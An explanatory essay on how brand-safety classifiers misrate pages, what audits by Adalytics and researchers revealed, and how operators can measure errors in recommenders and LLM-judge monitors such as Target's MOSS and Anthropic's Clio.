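Early tools relied on lists of forbidden words. A list that contains "breast" can block an article about breast cancer research. Such lists also let bad content through. In 2017 AT&T, Pepsi and Verizon withdrew ads from YouTube after finding them beside extremist or otherwise inappropriate videos, even though YouTube had keyword-based controls. Suppliers now advertise AI that understands context, but crude mistakes have continued. Forrester's *The Brand Safety Industry Is [Redacted]* reports that brand-safety software marked *TIME* magazine's 2023 Person of the Year article, about Taylor Swift, as unsafe because it contained the word "feminism".

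If a brand-safety tool allows an ad on a bad page, anyone can take a screenshot and embarrass the brand, but wrongly blocking a good page leaves no such evidence. Another company's ad fills the space, perhaps at a lower price, and the advertiser assumes that the tool has protected it. The publisher may see its income fall, but it can't easily find out which ratings were responsible.

This gives suppliers a reason to block too much. Suppose a supplier expects one bad placement to cost it 100 times as much as one wrongly blocked page. It does best to block any page with a probability p of being bad for which

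100p > 1 − p,

which means any p above about 1 percent. If 1,000 articles each have a 2 percent chance of being bad, the supplier will block all of them, and about 980 will be harmless. The ratio of 100 is invented, but the supplier in this example isn't careless. It is minimizing its own costs, and publishers bear the cost of the 980 mistakes.

How much publishers lose is unclear. The ad-technology company CHEQ estimated in 2020 that careless or overcautious keyword blocking had cost American news publishers $2.8 billion, compared with the $12 billion they earned from digital advertising in 2019. CHEQ sells ad-verification software, so it had an interest in making keyword lists look expensive. Such totals can also overstate losses, since an advertiser that avoids one news article may spend the same money on another.

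The harm from bad placements is uncertain too. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which ads worked just as well when shown before controversial YouTube videos, and others in which offensive surroundings hurt the ad or the brand. Still, in a survey of more than 200 people at companies that spend over $10 million a year on advertising, more than 80 percent were concerned about brand safety. Respondents said they would pay nearly 50 percent more for a guarantee of safe placement.

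Wrongful blocking can also mainly affect one group. Smith and colleagues describe Bishop's 2021 study of software that helps advertisers choose social media influencers. One tool based its "family friendly" rating on a word list that included "gay" and "queer", so it systematically gave LGBTQ creators lower scores. A brand that used the tool would see only the lower score and hire someone else.

### Three ratings for one article

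Smith and colleagues compared the ratings of DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle, which has since closed its advertising business. They could do this because some publishers load the ratings through code in the reader's browser, where anyone who knows how to look can find them. The researchers visited 250 of the most popular news sites and found ratings on 55. They added four sites from a publisher that wanted to stay anonymous and dropped those that weren't in English or always required a subscription, which left 51. They collected data from 4,352 articles on these sites, of which 3,219 had a rating from at least one of the three companies. Many ratings were numeric codes, which a company that runs ad-bidding software helped to decode.

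Of the 3,219 articles, 1,416 (43.99 percent) received an unsafe rating from at least one company. The share was 52.14 percent on general news sites and 32.67 percent on sites about one subject, such as business or fashion. These shares are not error rates, because a toy maker may want to avoid even an excellent report about a war. But an advertiser that avoided every article that any company rated unsafe would miss much of the news. IAS rated every *Daily Mail* article in the sample unsafe.

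IAS looks the strictest of the three partly because of how the researchers scored it. IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so they counted an article as unsafe if IAS flagged a risk in any of its 29 categories. By that measure, 53.72 percent of the articles IAS rated were unsafe, compared with about 35 percent for DoubleVerify, which has 17 categories, and 22.22 percent for Oracle, which has ten. The companies also rated largely different sites, so these percentages aren't directly comparable.

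A fairer comparison uses the 672 articles that more than one company rated. The companies disagreed on 22.98 percent of the articles that exactly two of them rated. At least one company differed from the others on 41.57 percent of the articles that all three rated.

| Companies compared | Articles | Disagreement | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and IAS | 329 | 29.79% | 0.42 |
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14.06% | 0.53 |
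| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37.23% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 41.57% | 0.35 |

The figure for all three companies is less alarming than it looks, because three verdicts are harder to align than two. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. If each pair disagreed on 22.98 percent of articles, the three companies would fail to agree on one and a half times as many, or about 34 percent. All 89 articles came from Forbes, so they may not represent other sites.

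The last column corrects for agreement by luck. Two companies that call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they rate pages at random. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement that researchers observe and D_e is the disagreement they would expect if chance alone decided which articles got which verdicts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. IAS and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37 percent of articles, and their α of 0.19 implies that chance would have produced about 46 percent. Researchers usually want an α of at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions. None of the overall comparisons comes close. Oracle and DoubleVerify disagreed least often, but that is partly because both called most articles safe.

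### What the disagreements prove

Oracle and IAS disagreed on 98 of the 329 articles that only they rated. If they had been answering the same yes-or-no question, one of them would have been wrong each time. That would be at least 98 mistakes in 658 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 14.9 percent. The true rate could be higher, because two tools can agree on a wrong answer, for instance if both flag the word "breast". The comparison also can't show which company was wrong in each disagreement.

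IAS and Oracle use somewhat different definitions of unsafe content, which could account for much of the overall disagreement. IAS has categories for natural disasters and for negative coverage of politics and pop culture that Oracle lacks. IAS can therefore rate an article about a flood unsafe while Oracle rates it safe, and both can be right by their own definitions.

Differences between Oracle's and IAS's categories should not explain the 21 articles that Oracle rated unsafe and IAS rated safe, because IAS has a category that roughly matches each of Oracle's ten. Missing data could still explain some of these disagreements, since 232 of the articles with IAS ratings lacked scores for most IAS categories.

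Smith and colleagues limited the effect of differing definitions by comparing only categories that clearly matched. For each category, they left out articles that every company considered safe, because most articles have nothing to do with a topic such as terrorism. They also ignored differences in risk level, so a "low" and a "high" counted as agreement. Even so, the companies disagreed in 231 of 369 comparisons, or 62.60 percent.

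| Category | Companies | Articles flagged by at least one | Disagreements | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Oracle, IAS | 31 | 27 (87%) | 0.19 |
| Violence | IAS, DoubleVerify | 26 | 19 (73%) | 0.31 |
| Adult | Oracle, IAS | 23 | 14 (61%) | 0.54 |
| Crime | Oracle, IAS | 61 | 37 (61%) | 0.50 |
| Death or injury | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 42 | 24 (57%) | 0.56 |
| Terrorism | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 12 | 5 (42%) | 0.73 |

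The numbers of articles are small, and companies can define categories with the same name differently. One company may apply "hate speech" to any article that discusses hatred, and another only to articles that express it. That could explain why hate speech has one of the worst scores while terrorism, which is easier to recognize, has one of the best.

By reading the articles, the researchers found that all three tools made some mistakes that differing definitions can't explain. IAS rated an article about a software update for Samsung phones as high risk for drugs. Oracle linked a *New Yorker* article about Black identity to crime. DoubleVerify gave no warning for death or injury to an article reporting that exploding pagers in Lebanon had killed nine people and injured 2,750.

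IAS's ratings were also hard to reconcile with one another. Of 179 articles with a warning for "Adult" or "Sexual Content", only 24 had warnings in both categories. Differences between companies can't explain this, but the two categories may have different purposes. For example, a court report about a sexual assault could fit "Sexual Content" without being adult entertainment. But IAS also rated an article about building a highway in Arizona as a medium risk for adult content, which this distinction doesn't explain.

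Calculating each company's error rate from these disagreements would require a set of articles that people had rated carefully, which Smith and colleagues did not have. The study is also a little old for AI research, since the pagers exploded in September 2024, and newer models may do better.

### Ads on pages the tools should have caught

In August 2024 Adalytics, a company that sells ad-transparency services, published *“AI” brand safety technology*. The investigation began when the head of global media at a multinational brand asked Adalytics to review the brand's ad placements. Adalytics found some of the ads on pages with crude sexual titles, although the brand's agency, ad-buying platform and brand-safety supplier had all said that its campaigns were 100 percent safe.

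It then searched for similar pages and found ads from hundreds of major brands beside pornographic, violent or racist material. Most of the examples were on Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias about games, films and other subjects. Many of the ads carried code from DoubleVerify or IAS. Some contained encoded text mentioning a charge for brand safety, which suggests that the advertiser had paid for protection on that ad.

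Adalytics could also read IAS's ratings for the pages. IAS rated a page with a racial slur as its title at its lowest level of risk in all seven categories that Adalytics could see. The slur was in ornamental letters, which might have confused the software, but another page with a slur in ordinary letters got the same ratings. IAS did rate at least one explicit page as high risk for adult content.

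IAS gave some ordinary pages higher risk ratings. It rated a CNN article about a new space capsule as high risk for adult content, and an article about pumpkin spice lattes as medium risk for alcohol. It also rated the *Washington Post* home page as medium risk for violence at least once in 10 of the 12 months from April 2023. That rating may have been accurate, since front pages often report violence. But an advertiser with strict settings would have kept its ads off that page, while they could still have appeared beside a racial slur.

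IAS and DoubleVerify both replied that Adalytics had misunderstood what it saw. IAS said that its code on a page doesn't show that the advertiser had switched on blocking, and that almost all the tags in the screenshots belonged to services it sells to publishers. DoubleVerify said that all the tags in the screenshots it had received belonged to its own services for publishers. It added that one advertiser named in the investigation had chosen only to monitor most of its campaigns. It also said that the results didn't show how often such placements occur, because Adalytics had "arbitrarily" searched for racist terms.

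These are good objections to any claim that blocking failed. An advertiser that chose to monitor ads rather than block them would get the same result Adalytics captured, and a charge for brand safety doesn't show which settings the advertiser used. The objection about frequency is also sound, and Adalytics had itself written that it couldn't say how common the placements were or what caused them.

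The replies don't explain IAS's ratings, such as low risk for hate speech on a page with a slur in its title, because an advertiser's settings only determine what happens after a page is rated. IAS's best defense is that it has 29 categories, so another one might have flagged the page. Adalytics had no comparable evidence against DoubleVerify, whose ratings don't appear in the code of those pages, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*.

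AdExchanger's reporting also contradicts the claim of 100 percent safety. Its reporter opened such pages in a private browser window and saw ads for milk, packaged lunches and electronics. Rocky Moss, who runs the publisher-research company DeepSee, told Digiday (in *AI Briefing*) that any such classifier will make some mistakes and that selling one without disclosing this is dishonest. His point is hard to dispute, though he has an interest in the subject and one of Smith's co-authors works for his company.

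DoubleVerify also offered its customers' silence as evidence, writing that "no customer has expressed concerns about the accuracy of our content categories". That is weak evidence if customers can't see the errors. Several media buyers told Adalytics that their suppliers reported how many ads were unsafe across a site, but not which pages the ads ran on. Half a dozen buyers and marketers told AdExchanger that they had serious doubts about the ratings. They may not have told DoubleVerify, or DoubleVerify may not have counted their doubts as complaints.

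### Safe according to whom?

In February 2025 Adalytics said that, while studying ads shown to bots, it had come across an archived page on which a major advertiser's ads appeared with what looked like sexual imagery of a young child. It stopped looking at the page and reported it to the authorities. The page was from imgbb.com, a free image-sharing site that let people upload pictures anonymously and hide them from search engines. A US child-protection organization had notified the site dozens of times between 2021 and 2023 that it was hosting child sexual abuse material.

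Several large advertisers told Adalytics that their brand-safety suppliers had marked 100 percent of the measured ads on the site as safe or suitable. Archived pages showed that some of these advertisers' ads had appeared beside explicit sexual content.

DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) gives a partial explanation. The company's software rates a page only after the page has carried a certain number of ads, because rating every page on the internet would be impractical. Customers can choose to block unrated pages, and DoubleVerify said that most users of its main pre-bid product did. It had rated some busier pages on the site as adult content and had blocked tens of thousands of ads there in the previous 30 days. It also pointed out that Adalytics had no data explicitly showing a DoubleVerify customer's ad beside illegal abuse material.

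A threshold makes sense for a newspaper, where a few thousand articles get most of the visits, but it works badly for a site with a huge number of rarely visited pages. If the threshold is 1,000 ads and a site has 100,000 pages that each show 50, the site shows five million ads and the tool rates none of its pages.

Unrated pages might also explain how a report could reach 100 percent. Suppose an advertiser's ads appear 1,000 times on a site, 100 times on rated pages that are all harmless and 900 times on unrated ones. The report will show 100 percent if it leaves out the unrated pages or counts them as safe. DoubleVerify didn't say in its statement whether it does either, and Adalytics didn't say which supplier had produced each report. But a customer who reads "100 percent safe" is unlikely to guess that 90 percent of the ads may have appeared on pages nobody had checked.

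DoubleVerify said that its customers' ads on the site made up 0.000047 percent of everything it had measured in those 30 days, or about one in 2.1 million. This suggests that very little of its customers' money went there. It provides almost no evidence of the tool's accuracy on such pages, because the percentage would be the same whether the tool had judged all of them correctly or none.

A supplier could have avoided this mistake without better AI. The child-protection organization published the number of notices it sent to each site, so a supplier could have checked that list and excluded the whole site. DoubleVerify blocked the site after Adalytics published its findings. It also said it would apply stricter standards to image-sharing sites and create a new category for sites where people exchange files.

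### Who checks the monitor?

These audits were possible only because the suppliers didn't keep all their ratings on their own servers. Adalytics and Smith's team relied on ratings, tags and archived pages that publishers and browsers happened to expose. Smith and colleagues found readable ratings on only 55 of the 250 news sites they visited. Advertisers also use these tools on social media, where outsiders generally can't see the ratings. AdExchanger notes that Adalytics didn't examine Reddit because Reddit doesn't allow outside code on its pages. In 2020 IAS offered a public demonstration of one of its tools. A nonprofit tested it and publicized the results, and IAS allegedly took the demonstration down the next day.

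Reddit has a conflict of interest because it rates its own forums for advertisers. A 2024 study by Vargo, Hopp and Agarwal, which Smith and colleagues summarize, compared Reddit's safety ratings with scores from Perspective, a tool that measures how toxic a text is. The study found signs of misclassification, particularly on busy forums, where Reddit may have had the most advertising revenue to lose from a bad rating. The comparison doesn't prove that money influenced the ratings, because a forum can be unsuitable for ads without being toxic, as when people discuss drugs politely. But advertisers can reasonably trust a rating less when a bad one would cost the rater money. DoubleVerify and IAS have a milder version of this conflict because they also earn money from publishers.

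Customers were in a better position to check than outsiders. According to AdExchanger's *DoubleVerify Touts Its Rockerbox Deal, But Shares Slide On A ‘Disappointing’ Q4*, DoubleVerify had offered page-level reports before 2025, but only to customers who asked. Advertisers had little reason to ask while their summaries showed no problems. One suspicious executive prompted the August 2024 investigation, and an accident led to the one in February 2025.

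On the day of the February report, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to DoubleVerify's chief executive (U.S. Senate letter, 2025). They complained that advertisers still couldn't verify where their ads appeared, and that DoubleVerify generally withheld detailed page-level data over the long term. Later that month, in response to public pressure, the company made page-level reports available to all customers. Its chief executive described this as a transparency measure rather than a source of growth. The reports help only if somebody reads them, and a large campaign can appear on far more pages than any marketing department will check.

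Accreditation had not exposed the problems. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body, had certified both DoubleVerify and IAS for brand safety. The Media Rating Council, which audits companies that measure advertising, had accredited DoubleVerify for some services, including detecting unsafe sites and apps. Smith and colleagues point out that the council's guidelines contain no specific definitions or examples of safe and unsafe content. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company follows its own procedures without finding out whether it rates articles correctly. The senators also wrote to both bodies, according to AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*.

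Outside auditors also make mistakes, and a company can sue them. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in 2025 over a third investigation, published that March, into ads shown to bots rather than ads on unsafe pages. DoubleVerify says it removes such ads from customers' bills afterward and that Adalytics ignored this. It also says at least 62 of 115 screenshots supposedly showing its customers' ads had no apparent connection to DoubleVerify. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*, the Media Rating Council similarly criticized Adalytics for examining filtering before the sale when the industry standard relies on filtering afterward.

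On April 27, 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let most of DoubleVerify's case against Adalytics go ahead, including claims of false advertising and defamation. A judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so he did not rule that the investigation was wrong. Tushnet (2026) explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* that Adalytics' general warnings about causes and amounts weren't enough, because they didn't disclaim the specific implication that DoubleVerify's customers were paying for bots. The August 2024 investigation contains very similar warnings. An auditor who finds a supplier's tag on a bad page would be wise to state explicitly that the tag doesn't show whether blocking was on.

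Smith and colleagues want a common standard, with clear definitions, outside audits and a way for publishers to appeal. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry group, had provided shared definitions, but it closed in August 2024 after X, formerly Twitter, sued. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since made a replacement harder to organize. It alleged that the six biggest advertising agencies had broken competition law by agreeing on common brand-safety standards, which it said cut off money from disfavored political views. A court has approved an order that Havas, the last of the six, accepted in a case the FTC filed on June 30, 2026. The order bars Havas from making agreements that set common standards, and the other five are under similar orders.

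These orders apply to agencies that decide where ads go. They don't obviously prevent researchers from publishing a set of articles with careful human ratings. Anyone could use the set to test a tool without agreeing to avoid any particular article, and buyers could find out how often each supplier is wrong, and in which direction. Smith and colleagues say they are exploring how to design such a set in consultation with the suppliers.

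Customers have stayed with DoubleVerify. Rijo (2026) reports in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* that the company's revenue rose 9 percent, to $205.6 million, in the third quarter of 2026. Nielsen, best known for measuring television audiences, agreed in August to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion, and the sale was still pending in early November. Advertisers may have reasonably decided that an imperfect monitor is better than none, but most of them still have no independent measure of its accuracy.

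## How to find errors nobody reports

Even if nobody complains, an operator can find out how often its system misreads people. It can have people judge a random sample of the ads or recommendations it has shown, checking whether each one suited the page, question or product it appeared with. This measures the mismatch rate directly, so it takes far fewer cases than looking for small changes in clicks.

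Take the earlier example, in which the share of mismatched ads rises from 14 to 20 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, the number of ads to judge in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.06² ≈ 610.

Detecting the same change through clicks took about 1.1 million impressions per version. If two people each judge 610 ads and spend a minute on each ad, they do about 20 hours of work between them.

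The calculation assumes the judges never make a mistake. A sample this size is also nearly useless for finding rare errors. If one ad in 10,000 has a particular fault, the sample has only a 6 percent chance of including an example.

### What other checks can find

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a random sample | Common mismatches, whether or not anyone noticed them | Rare errors, and purposes that the text doesn't reveal |
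| Comparing independent classifiers | Cases where at least one classifier is probably wrong | Mistakes that the classifiers share |
| Planting requests with a known purpose | Failures on purposes the tester thought of | Purposes the tester didn't think of |
| Asking a few random users at the moment | Purposes that only the person knows | People who don't answer, and mistakes that please people |
| Withholding recommendations from a control group | Slow effects on spending and use | Which recommendations were wrong |
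| Following outcomes after the click | Purchases that people regret | Everybody who didn't click |

Comparing classifiers takes little work because nobody has to label anything first. Disagreements among brand-safety vendors exposed many doubtful ratings but couldn't show which vendor was right. An operator can find out which of its own classifiers is right by having people judge the cases where the classifiers disagree.

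A tester plants a request by choosing a purpose and then writing a question that fits it, such as one from somebody determined to keep an old watch. The tester then knows which ads would be wrong. The outside tests of ChatGPT, including the sock-puppet audit, could have done more of this, since whoever writes a prompt can decide what the imaginary person wants.

Planted cases can also measure how good a detector is. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) evaluates a checker that looks for information silently lost when software converts conversations between different AI services' formats. The checker caught 1,595 of 2,129 planted faults, or 75 percent, and raised no false alarms on 335 harmless changes. On real bugs from the past, it caught 9 of 12 in one set of requests and 6 of 11 in another. These samples are small, but a detector could easily do worse on real faults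 than on planted ones.

Researchers can also test a recommender with simulated customers. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play shoppers with known purchase histories and criticize the recommendations they got. These criticisms can help show whether a recommender is favoring popular items, offering too little variety or missing what somebody wants this week. A fall in an accuracy score doesn't distinguish these causes. But the simulated shoppers have only the purposes that the language model gives them.

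Real people can report purposes that nobody else would guess. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys in which Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they were watching matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for identifying people's true interests had a precision of 48.3 percent, so about half the matches they found were wrong. Meta weights the survey answers to correct for who was sampled and who replied, but this works only if people who ignore the survey would have answered like similar people who replied. Somebody annoyed by a bad recommendation may be less willing to answer. An ad company would also have to ask what the person was trying to do.

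A control group that gets no recommendations can show whether the recommendations do any good overall. If its members find what they need as often as other users do and come back more often, the recommendations are probably a nuisance. The experiment costs the operator any revenue that recommendations would have earned from that group. It also needs many people, because individual sales vary so much.

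Tracking what people do after they click is the best way to catch mistakes that please them at first. The operator can check whether a buyer returned the smartwatch, or asked again a week later how to free a stuck balance wheel. But if people click on an ad only 1.3 percent of the times it is shown, this method gives no information about the other 98.7 percent.

Some silent errors can be found without anyone judging relevance. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a check at Tencent that compares the weight operators set for each item with the weight the system actually used, which the software calculates from the system's scores. One item's effective weight was 67 times lower than the setting. No user could have reported this, because users have nothing to complain about when an item almost never appears.

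### How Target monitors its recommendations

Judging samples by hand every few hours would be expensive, so the American retailer Target uses an LLM judge. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, whose name stands for Model Sanity Service. It has run for more than six months on recommendations, search results and promotional offers.

For recommendations, MOSS works as follows:

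1. Every four hours it samples products, favoring those with the most traffic but giving rarely viewed ones a minimum chance.
2. It collects the items that Target's recommender shows with each product.
3. OpenAI's o3 model reads the titles and a description of what the recommendations are for. They may be related items, substitutes, or bundles of things that people usually buy together. The model gives each pair a score from 1 to 10 and a short reason.
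4. A score of 3 or less raises an alert. A second prompt then asks the model to classify the failure, for example as the wrong category, the wrong intent, bad data or a mistake by the judge.
5. Staff review the alerts and can question a chatbot about patterns in the logs.

One alert concerned a gift set of baby pacifiers, for which the recommendations included a novel for teenagers and a skincare set for adults.

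To find out how good the judge was, two experts independently labeled 498 pairs, a third of them from each kind of recommendation. They saw full product details but not the model's scores. They agreed on 85.34 percent of the pairs. Since most pairs were fine, they would have agreed on 71.1 percent by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was

κ = (0.8534 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.49.

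That is only moderate agreement, and most of the disputes were over borderline cases. A third expert settled them, leaving 87 pairs (17.5 percent) that deserved an alert. With the original prompt, o3 agreed with each of the first two experts about 84 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. A better model might make fewer clear mistakes, but it couldn't remove the doubt about what counts as a good bundle.

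Nesen and colleagues compared several judges on 421 of these pairs, the ones for which Target also had embeddings built from shopping behavior and product categories:

| Judge | Mismatches caught (recall) | Good pairs flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, original prompt | 75.3% | 12.6% |
| o3, deployed prompt | 58.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 76.6% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original prompt | 71.4% | 11.9% |
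| Target's embeddings | 63.6% | 16.9% |

The version Target deployed misses 42 percent of mismatches, compared with 25 percent for the original prompt. Target chose it because software could read its answers more easily, it did better on related items, which Target monitors most, and it reduced alerts to a number reviewers could handle. This is a reasonable trade for a team with limited time, but it means the alert rate partly reflects how many alerts the staff can read.

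The new prompt kept the same descriptions of what each kind of recommendation is for and changed only the answer format and scoring instructions. Even so, its recall on substitutes fell from 63 to 32 percent. The effect on GPT-5 was worse. The probability that it scored a randomly chosen bad pair lower than a randomly chosen good one fell from 0.84 to 0.53, barely better than chance. A team that changes its judge's prompt therefore has to test the judge again, even if the change looks trivial.

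### Two defects at Target

In the first case, alerts on related items clustered among rarely viewed products in a few categories. Staff traced them to an error in the statistics behind Target's collaborative filter. Nesen and colleagues note that the affected products had so little traffic that the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in total clicks or sales. The earlier fault in repair questions was similar, but at Target nobody had to think of examining those products separately, because the alerts already showed where the trouble was.

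The second defect was in bundles. For a children's board book, the recommender offered other books from the same series, which scored 9 or 10, along with an adult horror paperback and an adult romance, which each scored 1. The bad items came from a secondary source that the system used to fill the remaining slots in the list.

Target tested newer bundling algorithms offline on 99 products. The share of pairs that raised an alert fell from 41.6 to 9.8 percent. The new algorithms also returned much shorter lists, with 348 items in all compared with 995. By my count that would be

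 about 414 low-scoring items before the change and 34 after it, while the number of acceptable items fell from about 581 to 314. Part of the improvement therefore came from leaving spaces empty, a form of the abstention described earlier. Shoppers may well prefer three good suggestions to six good ones mixed with four bad ones, but the test can't show that, because the same LLM judge that found the fault also graded the repair. Nesen and colleagues leave a live test of the effect on shoppers to future work.

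### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

In one monitoring run, the deployed judge scored 1,773 pairs and flagged 28.4 percent of them. This isn't the mismatch rate, because the judge misses some bad pairs and flags some good ones. If θ is the true share of mismatches, then

alert rate = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (alert rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

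Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. With Target's figures,

θ = (0.284 − 0.117) / (0.584 − 0.117) ≈ 0.36.

About 634 of the 1,773 pairs would then be mismatches. The judge would have caught 370 of them, missed 264, and raised about 133 false alerts.

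Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty puts the true rate between about 26 and 47 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels, since Target measured the judge's recall on only 77 mismatched pairs. Labeling more mismatched pairs by hand would narrow the range much more than having o3 score millions more products, which would reduce it from about 21 percentage points to 19.

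The range accounts for sampling error but not for a change in the judge's error rates. The 36 percent figure assumes that those rates were the same in production as on the benchmark, but they may have differed. Related items made up a third of the benchmark but 60 percent of the production run. Recall can also vary a lot between tasks. When Target adapted the prompt to search results, o3 caught 91.4 percent of mismatches. The production sample was also weighted toward popular products, so 36 percent is not the share of bad pairs in the whole catalog.

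Target's bundle test shows how the correction can fail. For the new algorithms, the correction gives (0.098 − 0.117) / 0.467, or about −4 percent, but a rate can't be negative. The true rate may be close to zero, with chance variation in the sample pushing the estimate below it, or the judge may flag fewer good pairs in these lists than it did in the benchmark.

An operator that compares an old recommender with a new one should label some outputs from each, because a judge's error rates can differ between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which using the same error rates for two models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The formula divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which measures how well the judge separates good outputs from bad. For one judge, this value was 0.38 on one model's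 answers and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

A reviewer could test the 36 percent estimate directly, with little work, by reading 50 random pairs that MOSS logged but did not flag. If the estimate is right, about 21 percent of the unflagged pairs are mismatches, so the reviewer should find about ten. Reviewing only the alerts can show how many are false, but not how many mismatches the judge missed.

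### Alarms that are set too high

An imperfect judge also makes changes harder to detect. With the deployed judge's error rates, a rise in true mismatches from 14 to 20 percent would raise the alert rate only from 18.2 to 21.0 percent. Detecting that takes about 3,150 pairs per period, compared with 610 with a perfect judge. This is still manageable, since two runs as large as the one above would cover it.

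MOSS's automatic alarms would probably not go off, however. One goes off when the alert rate in the current run is at least 15 percentage points higher than in the past week. Another goes off when the past week's rate is at least 10 points higher than the past month's. If the alert rate climbed by half a point every day, it would rise by 15 points in a month without setting off either alarm. The weekly average would be less than 6 points above the monthly one. MOSS also tracks average scores, which could reveal some changes that the alert rate doesn't. Nesen and colleagues describe the thresholds as initial settings, chosen partly to avoid tiring the staff with alarms.

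The alarms are also meant to detect changes in the judge itself. Target reaches o3 through an outside service, and the supplier could alter the model without telling anyone. Regularly rescoring the same human-labeled pairs would reveal such a change more clearly than the alarms do, because those pairs stay the same while the catalog and the shoppers change.

### What the judge can't see

MOSS's judge receives product titles but no information about the shopper. In the notation of Herlihy and colleagues, it has the input x and the output y but not the intent Θ. It can identify oven cleaner as a poor recommendation to go with beer, but not whether this shopper wanted anything besides beer. Target uses the description of the placement as a proxy for the shopper's purpose, so MOSS measures whether a recommendation does what the placement is meant to do. This is useful, but recommendations with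 a perfect score could still include intent-inference errors.

An ad company could give its judge the whole conversation. The judge could then reject the smartwatch, because the woman with the stopped watch had asked about a balance wheel. But if someone had written only the word "watch", the conversation wouldn't show what they meant.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the recommender. This risk is probably modest at Target, because a collaborative filter and a language model tend to make different kinds of mistakes. It is greater where one language model picks the ads and a similar one grades them. If both treat a question about old watches as a sign of interest in new ones, the judge will approve the error. SE Ranking's comparison with random pairs would also miss it, because the ad matches the question's topic. Only people's accounts of what they wanted, or test requests with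 a known purpose, would reveal it.

A judge that detects a problem doesn't help if the software around it discards the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in the transcripts of one batch of test conversations, but the automatic check had caught only two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

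The language model had flagged many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had only three headings, for intent, brand voice and personalization, and the model filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation had failed did not use these scores. It covered only crashes and violations of a few fixed rules.

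Rogan and Gladen's correction can't fix a check like this, because when the alert rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number however many defects there are. Before trusting a monitor that raises no alerts, an operator should plant some faults and see whether an alert reaches a person. An ad company should also make sure its scoring form has a category for people who didn't want to buy anything.

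Human reviewers miss things as well. When two people separately read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found nine. In most of their disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

### How AI developers search their logs

Developers of general chatbots have a harder task than Target because people use chatbots for almost anything, so a list of known failures will be incomplete. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had thought to look for. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the person wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The software drops groups with too few people or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains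 private information. Analysts see the summaries and group sizes but not the conversations.

Clio put 94 percent of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics in the right broad category. Anthropic used it to find accounts that were working together to produce search engine spam, which single conversations didn't reveal. It also used Clio to identify where its safety classifiers flagged too much or too little. An ad company could use a similar tool to examine what each person was trying to do and whether the ad would have helped. It could then see if a large group of people who were repairing things had been shown ads for replacements, even if nobody had complained.

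Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. This is the same forced choice described in earlier sections, but here it affects the monitor. The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic also advises against using the sizes of open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. It recommends using fixed categories for counting and open-ended groups for understanding what each category contains.

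Mistakes in this kind of analysis can also go unnoticed. Three outside research groups used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one question's results because it strongly suspected faulty wording.

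Studying very rare cases requires very large samples. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002 percent of American conversations. If the whole sample was American, that is about five conversations, and chance alone could have made it two or ten.

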